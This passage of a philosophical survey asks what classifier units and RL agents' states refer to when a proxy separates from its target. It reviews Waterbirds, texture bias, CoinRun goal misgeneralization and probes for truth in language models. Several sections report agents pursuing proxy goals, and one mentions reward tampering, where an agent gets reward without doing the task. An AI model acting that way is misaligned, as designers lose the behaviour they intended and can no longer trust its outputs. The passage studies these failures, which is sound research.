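On this account, R's content stayed the same through the shift, but cases where that content is undecided became much more common. Their rarity during training would explain why nobody had a reason to ask about them then. The account's weakness is that someone has to supply the list of candidate referents. If R also partially referred to pasture and to large animals, even fewer of its activations would be correct on every interpretation.

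Field allowed that a term's reference can become more definite. After Einstein, physicists could use "mass" for only one of the two quantities. Retraining could presumably make R's reference more definite too, by making R respond to cows wherever they stand. With the weights frozen, only a change in how people use R could do this.

In an essay on "human-like philosophy" in AI systems, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, compares familiar uses of a human concept to training data and unfamiliar cases to data from a different distribution. He thinks that in many unfamiliar cases there may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, even though we care how it is extended. One example is whether our existing moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. He adds that when two philosophers disagree about such a case, it isn't always clear whether they started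 with different concepts or extended the same one differently. The same uncertainty applies to R, because we could describe its response to empty meadows as a new content or as one way of extending an old one.

Despite Carlsmith's point, the classifier's label "cow" is wrong for an empty meadow, which our concept of a cow clearly excludes. A hybrid of a cow and a bison would be a hard case for the designers, because they may never have formed any intention about it. Carlsmith's point applies more naturally to R, for which a photograph of only a cow or only grass is unfamiliar.

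### What "high risk" means in a credit-scoring system

Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to neural networks. They imagine a program called SmartCredit, which uses a person's financial records and social media activity to assess how risky it would be to lend to her. When it rates an applicant named Lucie as high risk, they ask what makes the rating about risk. On Kripke's theory, a word refers to something because someone first named that thing and later speakers intend to preserve the reference. SmartCredit never named anything and has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract description of what people do when they name things, and ask whether something in a network's training also fits it.

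They propose that training anchors the program to a property. SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because programmers labelled past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", and training penalized outputs that disagreed with those labels.

The labels can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a programmer labels three people "high risk" although they repaid their loans. If the program is anchored to the property that the labelled people actually share, its content might be "high risk, or one of these three people". If it is anchored to the property the programmer meant to mark, its content is simply "high risk". For the cow classifier, accurate labels would give the content "cow" either way, as long as a few of the cows stood on bare ground. All the photographs labelled "cow" would then show a cow, but not all would show grass. The output "cow" would keep that content after the shift,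 and would be false at an empty meadow. This doesn't settle what R refers to, and Cappelen and Dever expect internal states to be harder to interpret than outputs.

Their appendix considers what happens to a network's reference after anchoring. If someone trains a duck recognizer in Oslo and emails a copy to Austin, is the copy also about ducks? In a harder case, a network is trained on Pacific black ducks, and a program then uses a description of another species, the eider, to adjust the network's weights until it recognizes eiders. The network was never trained on a photograph of an eider, so it is unclear whether its outputs are about eiders.

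The appendix also describes a cancer detector that adjusts its own categories after training, until it often disagrees with its original labels. It may have learned to correct its makers' mistakes about cancer, found a medically sounder category than cancer, or drifted to a collection of blood measurements that nobody has any reason to track. We can't tell from the disagreement which of these has happened, or whether the outputs still refer to cancer. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to talk about these systems.

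Moving a network can change what its outputs are about without changing what they mean. Another of the imaginary programs, Lockdown, reports whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its output "safe" is about whichever city it is running in, such as Oslo or Stockholm, much as the word "here" picks out different places while its meaning stays the same.

### Content that depends on the interpreter

Cappelen and Dever allow reference to change in a network that stays the same. They choose between possible contents by asking which interpretation gives the system's users the most knowledge. This depends partly on the environment and partly on what the users want to know. In one example, a program that reports on the US economy begins to rely mainly on data from California, and its reports become more accurate about California than about the country as a whole. Whether the reports are now about California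 depends on whether users care more about precision or coverage. Cappelen and Dever also adapt Evans's theory, arguing that the dominant source of a system's information can change even if the information does not, because which source counts as dominant depends on what interpreters care about.

We can try this on R. In the deployment photographs, far more of R's activations occur with a cow present than with grass present, so users would do better to read R as "cow". On a golf course with no cows, "grass" would usually be right and "cow" never would. So R might mean "cow" on the farm and "grass" on the golf course, with the same weights in both places. But being right most often cannot be the whole standard, because "cow or grass" would be right 98% of the time on the farm, yet it gives the user less information about what is in the photograph.

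This allows reference to change while the network stays frozen, but it also makes content depend on who is interpreting the network. A farmer and a botanist who used the same camera in the same field could give R different contents, and both would be correct. Users might also make a network's errors disappear by changing their interests. If the classifier began to fail on cows, they could take up an interest in grass, and R's past activations would look more accurate under the new interpretation. A theory that explains misrepresentation needs some limit on this, such as holding users' interests fixed while they assess the system. Someone who thinks content should not depend on interpreters at all will say that Cappelen and Dever have explained which interpretation of R is useful, and that this may differ from what R is about.

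Perhaps neither reading fits. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever argue that a system's contents might match none of our categories, and that an output reading "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk. R's mixture of animal outlines and grass texture could be a mild example. "Cow" and "grass" would then both be approximate translations, and a shift could make one of them more accurate without changing R's content.

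### Words inherited from training text

Language models learn words that people have already used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may be enough for the models' words to refer too. A model receives only strings of text, but those strings have "natural histories" that connect them to the world. They compare the model to a person who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. This person is still talking about Peano when repeating the claim, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano himself.

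On Kripke's theory, each speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to argue that language models don't inherit reference. Koch replies in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the intention is there to ensure that a word's later use continues its earlier use. He argues that a language model's design also ensures this, because training makes the model use words as they appear in its training text. He thinks the argument covers both names and terms such as "water" and "tiger".

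Koch's account implies that a frozen model keeps the reference it inherited. If people began to use "Madagascar" for a different island after the model's release, the model's word would still refer to the old one until someone trained it on newer text. A name the model picks up from a user refers only within that conversation, unless someone adds the conversation to the training data. Koch also adapts Evans's theory by treating the model's statistics about the words surrounding a name as the information associated with it. People's information about the name's bearer shaped those statistics, which stay the same while the weights are frozen, so changing the dominant source of that information would also take new training.

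Reference is less stable on other versions of externalism. If a word's reference depends on the current practice of a community, and a deployed model counts as a member, the reference of the model's words could change with the community's without any change in its weights. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the possibility that model outputs alter the practices of communities that adopt them. A frozen model could then contribute to a change in what its own words refer to. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports Pepp's (2025) suggestion that a model comes into contact with objects through its users, because those objects shaped what the users wrote. Such contact could in principle cause reference to drift after training. The paper objects that, when the input is text, someone other than the model perceived the objects, and the model gets no signal from the exchange when the user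 was wrong.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's natural history is not enough to determine its reference. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he holds that explaining why "water" refers to one thing and not another requires citing a difference between the two. The word's history on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because only H₂O was involved in that history. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever people used the word in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was there too.

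The proxy, grass, raises the same problem for R because it appeared in nearly every training photograph of a cow. Ostertag considers whether deferring to experts could supply the missing difference, since chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O but not to pure oxygen. He replies that chemists' own use varies with context, and that a theory has to explain, without mentioning ordinary speakers' beliefs or intentions, how those speakers defer to the right uses. Appealing to the labellers would again help only with the classifier's output, not with R.

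Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, doubts that external history alone can determine what a model's words refer to. He imagines two companies that fine-tune copies of a model for different purposes and happen to end up with identical weights, and asks whether identical outputs from the two models would mean different things. He also imagines fine-tuning that leaves a model unchanged because it already performs so well. Some philosophers think that learning from human feedback is what makes a model's words refer, but Søgaard thinks it would be absurd if the fine-tuned version referred to things and the identical original did not, especially once people had made thousands of copies of both.

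Søgaard's alternative gives a role to internal structure. The relations between a model's representations of words resemble relations found elsewhere, such as those between representations of images. Sometimes the resemblance is close enough for researchers to match words in two languages without a dictionary. If reference depended on internal structure alone, using a model with frozen weights somewhere new would not change what it refers to. But Søgaard concludes that reference has both internal and external causes. He suggests that internal structure fixes reference for concepts such as colour, while chains of communication fix it for names. On this mixed view, identical networks could still differ in what their names refer to, so he cannot reject every such difference as absurd. Putnam's Twin Earth example already described internally identical doubles whose words refer to different things.

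### What would a change of content predict?

If R's weights stay the same, so does its response to each photograph. A sceptic can therefore ask what we would learn from the claim that R used to mean "cow" and now means "grass", since we can already predict the classifier's behaviour without deciding what R means. In a language model, activations can change during a conversation, which at least gives researchers something to measure.

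Philosophers sometimes make a similar point with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Landau and Keren use him to ask whether representation requires the right history. Swampman would behave just as the original person would, so if he lacks her thoughts, their absence does not affect his behavior. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that researchers could avoid the issue by studying only narrow content, which depends on a system's internal states alone. A frozen network's narrow content would not change with its surroundings, but we could not use it to determine whether R's activation at an empty meadow was a mistake about cows.

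The externalist can reply that we want to explain more than outputs. Suppose thieves replace a farmer's herd with replicas so realistic that the photographs from his camera are identical to the pixel. The classifier's weights are also unchanged, so it reports as many cows as before. But the farmer used to find animals to milk when he acted on its reports, and now he doesn't. To explain the difference we have to mention cows, and the content of the reports connects what the network does to whether the farmer succeeds. Nicholas Shea's theory makes this connection part of what gives a state its content. As Søgaard describes the theory, a correspondence between a system's internal states and the world is enough for content if it directly explains how the system performs its task. Søgaard also reports Frances Egan's objection that which explanation counts as direct depends partly on what we find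 simple, and that such judgements cannot determine what a state is about.

Even if Egan is wrong, the reply is better support for stable content than for re-pointing. The report "cow" misled the farmer because it still meant "cow" when there were no cows. If it had come to mean "model cow" after a few months, it would have been true, and we would need something else to explain why he had no milk. The traveller on Twin Earth is different because XYZ quenches her thirst and fills her bath, so there is a new pattern of success for her new content to explain. By this standard, a shift that only makes a classifier fail is no reason to say its states have acquired new contents.

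A greenkeeper might later connect R to a sprinkler and successfully use R to find grass. R would have a new pattern of success, and an externalist could say that R had come to mean "grass". But the sceptic can point out that R's existing responses to grass already predict the sprinkler's success. If R was as good a guide to grass during training, the sprinkler would have worked then too, so its success does not show that R's content has changed.

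## What do image classifiers and game-playing agents follow when proxy and target separate?

The cow unit, R, is invented, so we can stipulate how it responds to a cow on sand. With a real network, researchers have to find or make cases in which the target and the proxy separate, then measure which one the output follows. Researchers ran several well-known experiments of this kind between 2018 and 2022, on image classifiers and on agents that learned to play simple games. Models are now much larger, but the simple designs of these older experiments make it easier to see what their results imply about content.

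### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to associate a species with a place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on images that the same ten took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

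The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41% at the unfamiliar ones. The overall proportions of the species were similar in the two sets, so a change in base rates probably does not explain the difference. To reduce the influence of the background, the experimenters cropped each image to a box around the animal and trained a classifier on the crops. The error rate fell to 8% at the familiar cameras and 20% at the unfamiliar ones, which was still more than twice as high. The crops keep the lighting, the camera angle and some of the background, so we can't tell from these figures exactly which proxies the classifier used.

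Beery and colleagues also give an example that closely resembles R. A commercial image-recognition service labelled a photo of a cow in a pasture "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 0.99 confidence. For a photo of a cow on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

The camera-trap classifier still identified 59% of the animals correctly at unfamiliar cameras, so it had probably learned more than which species live where, which counts against the view that its states were about places all along. Its "coyote" state might have been about coyotes but less accurate in new places, or it might always have been about some mixture of animal and setting. Re-pointing, a change in what the state is about, is harder to defend. The experimenters fixed the weights before the test, so the classifier would have labelled each unfamiliar image the same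 way whether it came first or last. If a change of content caused the errors, it must have happened immediately. The same is true of any test on a network with fixed weights.

*WildIng* (2026) combines these images with camera-trap photographs from the African savanna to test whether a model can recognize animals in a different part of the world.

### Elephant skin on a cat

Photographs of elephants usually show both an elephant's shape and its skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four classifiers had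 correctly recognized the original objects and textures.

People and classifiers chose from the same 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three classifiers ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

One likely reason is that a network can predict most ImageNet labels without using overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted each ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, a network limited to small patches reached only 10% on the same measure. A ResNet-50 trained on them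 classified by shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted.

These percentages partly reflect how the experimenters made the pictures. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the conflicting pictures seemed to contain much more texture than shape, since texture can cover the whole background. When the experimenters replaced the background with white and gradually restored it, the network's preference for texture increased steadily. A different set of pictures would give a different percentage, so a figure such as 22.1% does not measure how far the network's states are about shape.

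The results rule out the view that the output "elephant" depended on shape alone. But it is unclear whether the output was mistaken, because a cat's outline filled with elephant skin is neither a cat nor an elephant. The experimenters told the human observers that there was no right or wrong answer. The lack of a clear answer fits the view that the output's content was never settled, since shape and texture went together in the training photographs. Alternatively, the output may always have meant "elephant", and the network may have used texture to recognize elephants, just as we might recognize a friend by her voice. This defence works better for elephant skin, which is part of the elephant, than for the grass around a cow.

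### Waterbirds on land

The Waterbirds test uses a proxy that is clearly separate from the target. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. About 95% of the birds in the training set appeared on their usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

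The experimenters trained a classifier until it labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it got wrong most often, was only 60.0%.

The Waterbirds labels gave a reason to prefer the target to the proxy, unlike labels for photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The network's outputs matched the Waterbirds labels in all 56 cases, which makes it harder to claim that the content was never settled. But a large network can fit 56 images by learning details specific to them, which would not help it with new ones.

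A shorter training run supports this explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the classifier correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group in the training set and 6.7% of the worst group among new images. At that stage, it relied almost entirely on the background whenever bird and background conflicted. Full training raised accuracy on the worst group to 100% in the training set but only 60.0% among new images, so much of what the network learned about the exceptions did not carry over to new images. Still, a classifier that used only the background would have been wrong about nearly every new waterbird on land, so the fully trained classifier did not follow the background alone.

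Sagawa and colleagues also found that changing the training objective could change what the network followed. They minimized the loss for whichever group currently had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%.

### Retraining the last layer

These results don't show whether the network had failed to learn about the bird or had learned about it and given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these possibilities by replacing the weights in the last layer, which produces the scores for the labels. They kept the rest of the network fixed and fitted the new weights using a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

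Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The activations before the last layer did not change, so they must already have contained enough information to distinguish the birds on either background.

In another test, they trained networks on image sets with different proportions of birds on their usual background. Without retraining the last layer, they then tested the networks on both the ordinary images and images of birds against plain grey.

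| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had never processed a bird on an unusual background, and it often classified images by the background when bird and background conflicted. Yet with the background removed, it classified birds almost as well as the other networks did. The experimenters also found that a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network outputs "landbird". If plain grey replaces the forest, the background adds almost nothing and the network outputs "waterbird".

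The output therefore resembles the version of R that has separate routes for animal outlines and grass texture. Fodor's conditions did not determine that version's content. The grey images also show that information about the bird affected the original network's output. The background often outweighed that information.

This excludes the view that the whole network represented nothing but the background. It also gives some support to a version of the proxy reading on which some units correctly represented the background but the last layer gave them too much weight. But it doesn't establish what any particular unit was about. If R responded to the background, a theorist who looks at how the network used R could still say that it was about the bird and was wrong. The success of the new last layer also doesn't prove that earlier units represented the bird, since a classifier may extract information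 that the original network did not represent as such.

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognize birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on networks that had not been pretrained. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the network always followed the top digit on test images where the halves conflicted. A classifier fitted to the network's activations could still identify the bottom half well if it showed a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or dress. For cars and trucks, this worked well only if the halves also conflicted in some training images, though 1% was enough. Whether a network encodes the target thus depends on how much harder the target is to learn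 than the proxy, and on whether the two ever conflict in training.

ResNet-50's preference for texture seems to depend less on its last layer than on earlier ones. Retraining only the last layer on repainted images raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas a network trained on such images from the beginning reached 81.4%. Earlier layers therefore also had to change for the network to rely mainly on shape.

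Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained classifiers still rely on misleading correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset, and most existing methods for reducing reliance on the background then did noticeably worse. In a similar test with coloured digits, accuracy fell substantially for networks with a retrained last layer.

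These failures suggest that some of the improved classifiers had only replaced one proxy with another. If most of the waterbirds on land in the balanced set are gulls, new weights that pick out white feathers would do well until the rare group contained more ducks. A good score on a balanced set shows that the activations distinguish these waterbirds from these landbirds, but many features could do that, so the disjunction problem arises again, now between "waterbird" and "white bird" instead of "cow" and "grass".

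### Answering questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. They learn from far larger and more varied datasets than the Waterbirds networks did, but they also rely on proxies. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on questions involving 124 misleading correlations from realistic images. Even the best models often relied on the correlations.

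The experimenters also trained models further on artificial examples in which the correlations were unreliable. The models improved even on kinds of correlation that this training had not covered. More plausibly, the training reduced the influence of an object's surroundings in general, much as a new last layer reduces the influence of the background, since repairing a separate concept for each correlation would not have helped with the kinds not covered. Overall performance fell, perhaps because surroundings are often useful evidence. The further training may also have changed how earlier units respond, so we can't conclude that their content stayed the same.

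*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem partly to image collections in which objects repeatedly appear in characteristic places. It states that models may rely on the background even when the object is absent or other evidence contradicts the background. For example, a model might report a cow in an empty meadow.

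In this case, the model's answer and the visual state that produced it could have different contents. On Koch's account, the model's word "cow" refers to cows because that is what the word means in its training text, so the answer is false. The visual state might still be about grass, in which case it would be correct. As with R, tests of a model's answers can't rule out any of the four readings of the visual state.

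### The coin at the end of the level

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, so collecting it is the target, and moving to the far right is a proxy that coincides with the target.

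In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end but generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

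The coin may have had a little influence, since the trained agents missed it slightly less often than would an agent that cannot detect it and reaches it only by accident. However, *CoinRun* (2023), which reports a surplus of 3.63% for a similar agent, suggests that the agent may have become better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so survived longer and had more chances to run into coins.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and agents became much better at collecting it in the test. In another game, agents had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the experimenters let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The number of exceptions needed to change what an agent follows therefore varies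 from task to task.

Rare exceptions may not be enough, because an agent that ignores them loses little reward on average. Suppose that target and proxy call for different behaviour in 2% of levels, and that each level offers a reward of at most 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.02 per level on average, and training that finds only an approximately optimal policy could stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. It proposes training the agent to minimize the largest difference, on any level, between the possible reward and the agent's expected reward. An agent that does badly on one kind of level then has a high loss, however rare those levels are. The CoinRun result shows, however, that ordinary training sometimes makes good use of rare exceptions.

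### An agent with two proxies

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their agents, each of which had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was in view made no detectable difference.

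A further test let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor continued to the right through the wall all 114 times, though it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it if it had shared the critic's proxy. The critic seems to have learned to value the wall, and the actor to move right.

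The experimenters trained the critic to predict future reward, so its output is clearly wrong when there is a wall but no coin. The states that produce this output are more like R. If a state can mean "cow" only when cows affect it, then a state that the coin does not affect cannot mean "coin". So, at least on statistical theories and Fodor's, these states cannot have been about the coin but wrong. Someone who bases content on use can still say they were, since the coin at the wall made the critic's high estimates useful in training.

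The rewards in the training levels did not favor going to the coin over going to the wall, but these tests show that the finished critic was not equally sensitive to both. Because its weights were fixed after training, it would have responded to the wall in the same way at the end of training. We can call its content unsettled only if we consider the rewards in its training history and ignore how it came to respond. Since the actor and the critic followed different things, the agent as a whole may not have represented a single goal before the shift or acquired one after it.

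*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains some agents in a toy setting to pursue one object and then another, so their weights do change. A representation could therefore come to stand for something new in the second stage. The paper examines how well an agent's training history predicts its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which also matters for current AI systems because they typically go through several stages of training.

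### Wrong goals and missing abilities

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems that do not learn from rewards. Under its definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities needed for the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits a different task. A system counts as having those abilities if a little more training or a suitable prompt would enable it to perform the intended task well. The definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, so a system can meet it on any of the four readings.

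This definition connects the agents with the image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues say that goals are difficult to separate from abilities in a classifier. But a small amount of further training, retraining the last layer, enabled the Waterbirds network to classify birds well on either background. By Shah and colleagues' standard, the network arguably already had the ability and was using it for the wrong task. The network trained on digits paired with cars and trucks may not have had such an ability at all when the pairing had no exceptions.

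In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had evidence that following the partner was a mistake. Buckner would presumably deny that its states were already about the correct order, because the agent did not correct its behaviour in response to this evidence.

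Sometimes the agent creates the distribution shift itself. In another game, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this. The first agent was never rewarded for collecting a shield, so its training did contain information that distinguished useful shields from useless ones. But during training it seldom lost much by treating all shields as valuable.

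An agent in a third game never stopped learning. It gained reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it chopped so well that it destroyed nearly all of them. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few were left. Because its weights changed, a state that responded to trees could have changed its content during this time. The agent's behaviour is also consistent with the state keeping its content while the agent learned to act differently when that state was active.

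Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues about simple sums, such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the model had to ask the user for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model did well with one or three, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to answer once it knew all the values.

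A correct description of the task in the model's input did not ensure that the model followed it. An agent might even be able to state the intended task while pursuing a high score by other means. This would be strong evidence that the system represented the task somewhere, as the Waterbirds network represented the bird on grey backgrounds, but it would not show that the states guiding the agent's actions were about the task.

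The reward itself can be the proxy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, and says this can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. During training, the agent gets the reward by doing the task, but it may later find a way to get the reward without doing the task. Deciding whether the agent's goal was the task or the reward is the same kind of choice that a teleosemantic theorist faces in deciding whether a concept means "cow" or "labelled 'cow'".

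### Is there a correct way to generalize?

In CoinRun, collecting the coin and reaching the end would have earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent generalized in one of the ways its experience allowed. Critics can therefore object to the term "misgeneralization", which implies that the training levels pointed to one goal and the agent learned another. They can say that we call the result a mistake only because we already had the coin in mind.

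Langosco and colleagues describe a case in which this criticism seems right. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which the line was in its way. They call this misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, not gems. But neither object is a yellow line, so the original task doesn't determine which one the agent should prefer.

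CoinRun is different because the program that calculates the reward covers levels that the agent never played. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the goal as correctly specified, in the sense that the agent gets the reward if and only if it collects the coin. If the experimenters had moved the coin during training, the same program would have rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and not for reaching the end. We can check this by running the program, whereas we had to consult the labeller about photographs missing from a training set. This gives Dretske's defenders a standard of correction that doesn't depend on a teacher's intentions at the time, although someone had to write the program. But the agent learned only from the rewards it received, so the standard may still go beyond anything its states are about.

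The term is harmless if it only means that the agent's behaviour did not match what its designers wanted, as when programmers say their software did the wrong thing. We would need a further argument to conclude that the agent represented the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and introduces internally represented goals, which include learned representations that play a role similar to an explicit model of reward.

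Langosco and colleagues propose a way to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. For a path τ that the agent takes and a possible reward function R (here a function, not the cow unit), they use Bayes' theorem:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how probable the goal was before we observed anything, and P(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal is to take the path τ. On the training levels, "collect the coin" and "reach the end" give every path the same reward, so P(τ | R) is the same for both, and observing the agent in training can't change the odds between them. On the test levels, "reach the end" becomes more probable each time the agent runs past the coin.

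This is good evidence about what the agent pursues in the test. To conclude that it pursued the same thing in training, we have to assume its goal did not change when the coin moved. This assumption is natural because the weights are fixed, but a defender of re-pointing would reject it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that we can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One reason is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or moving it to another maze, but each answer leaves finer distinctions untested. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

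Moving the coin in CoinRun counted against "collect the coin" as a description of the agents' goal, and the wall that the character could pass through counted against "reach the wall" for the actor, so the attribution is not simply up to the observer. But these tests left other descriptions open, such as "move right" and "move right while avoiding danger". In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests with keys and made keys scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the last chests. Occasionally an agent also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had. The agent mistook these pictures for keys if its goal was to collect keys, but not if its goal was to reach anything that looked like a key.

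## Do concepts found inside language models keep their content in new contexts?

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin to find out what their agents pursued. Researchers looking for a concept inside a language model have to choose sentences that separate the concept from its proxies. They have paid particular attention to truth, partly because an internal state that tracked truth could help detect when a model outputs something it represents as false. Unlike R's response to a photograph, a language model's activations for a sentence depend on the text before it, so they can change during a conversation while the weights stay the same.

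### How researchers train a probe

A language model computes a list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model computes anything about the truth of a whole statement, that information would therefore be in the activations at the end of the statement.

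A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations as its input. To train one, researchers label a set of statements true or false, run each statement through the model, and record the activations for the final token at a chosen layer. The probe receives the activations and the labels, but not the text. A linear probe computes:

P(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, each with its average over the training statements subtracted, and w assigns a weight to each one. Training adjusts w until P(true) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, and does not change the language model. If the probe also does well on new statements, researchers call w a truth direction.

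If a probe separates true statements from false ones along a direction inside a model, that direction correlates with the labels for statements like those in the dataset. This is the kind of evidence needed under an informational theory of content, but the probe would do equally well by detecting any other property that the true statements shared and the false ones lacked. The model may have learned only such a proxy, or it may represent both truth and the proxy, and the probe may have picked out the wrong one.

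A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that list. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations that the probe uses and check whether the model's next move changes to fit the edited board.

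### Truth directions and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b. Their last-layer probes correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts and 72.2% of statements about companies.

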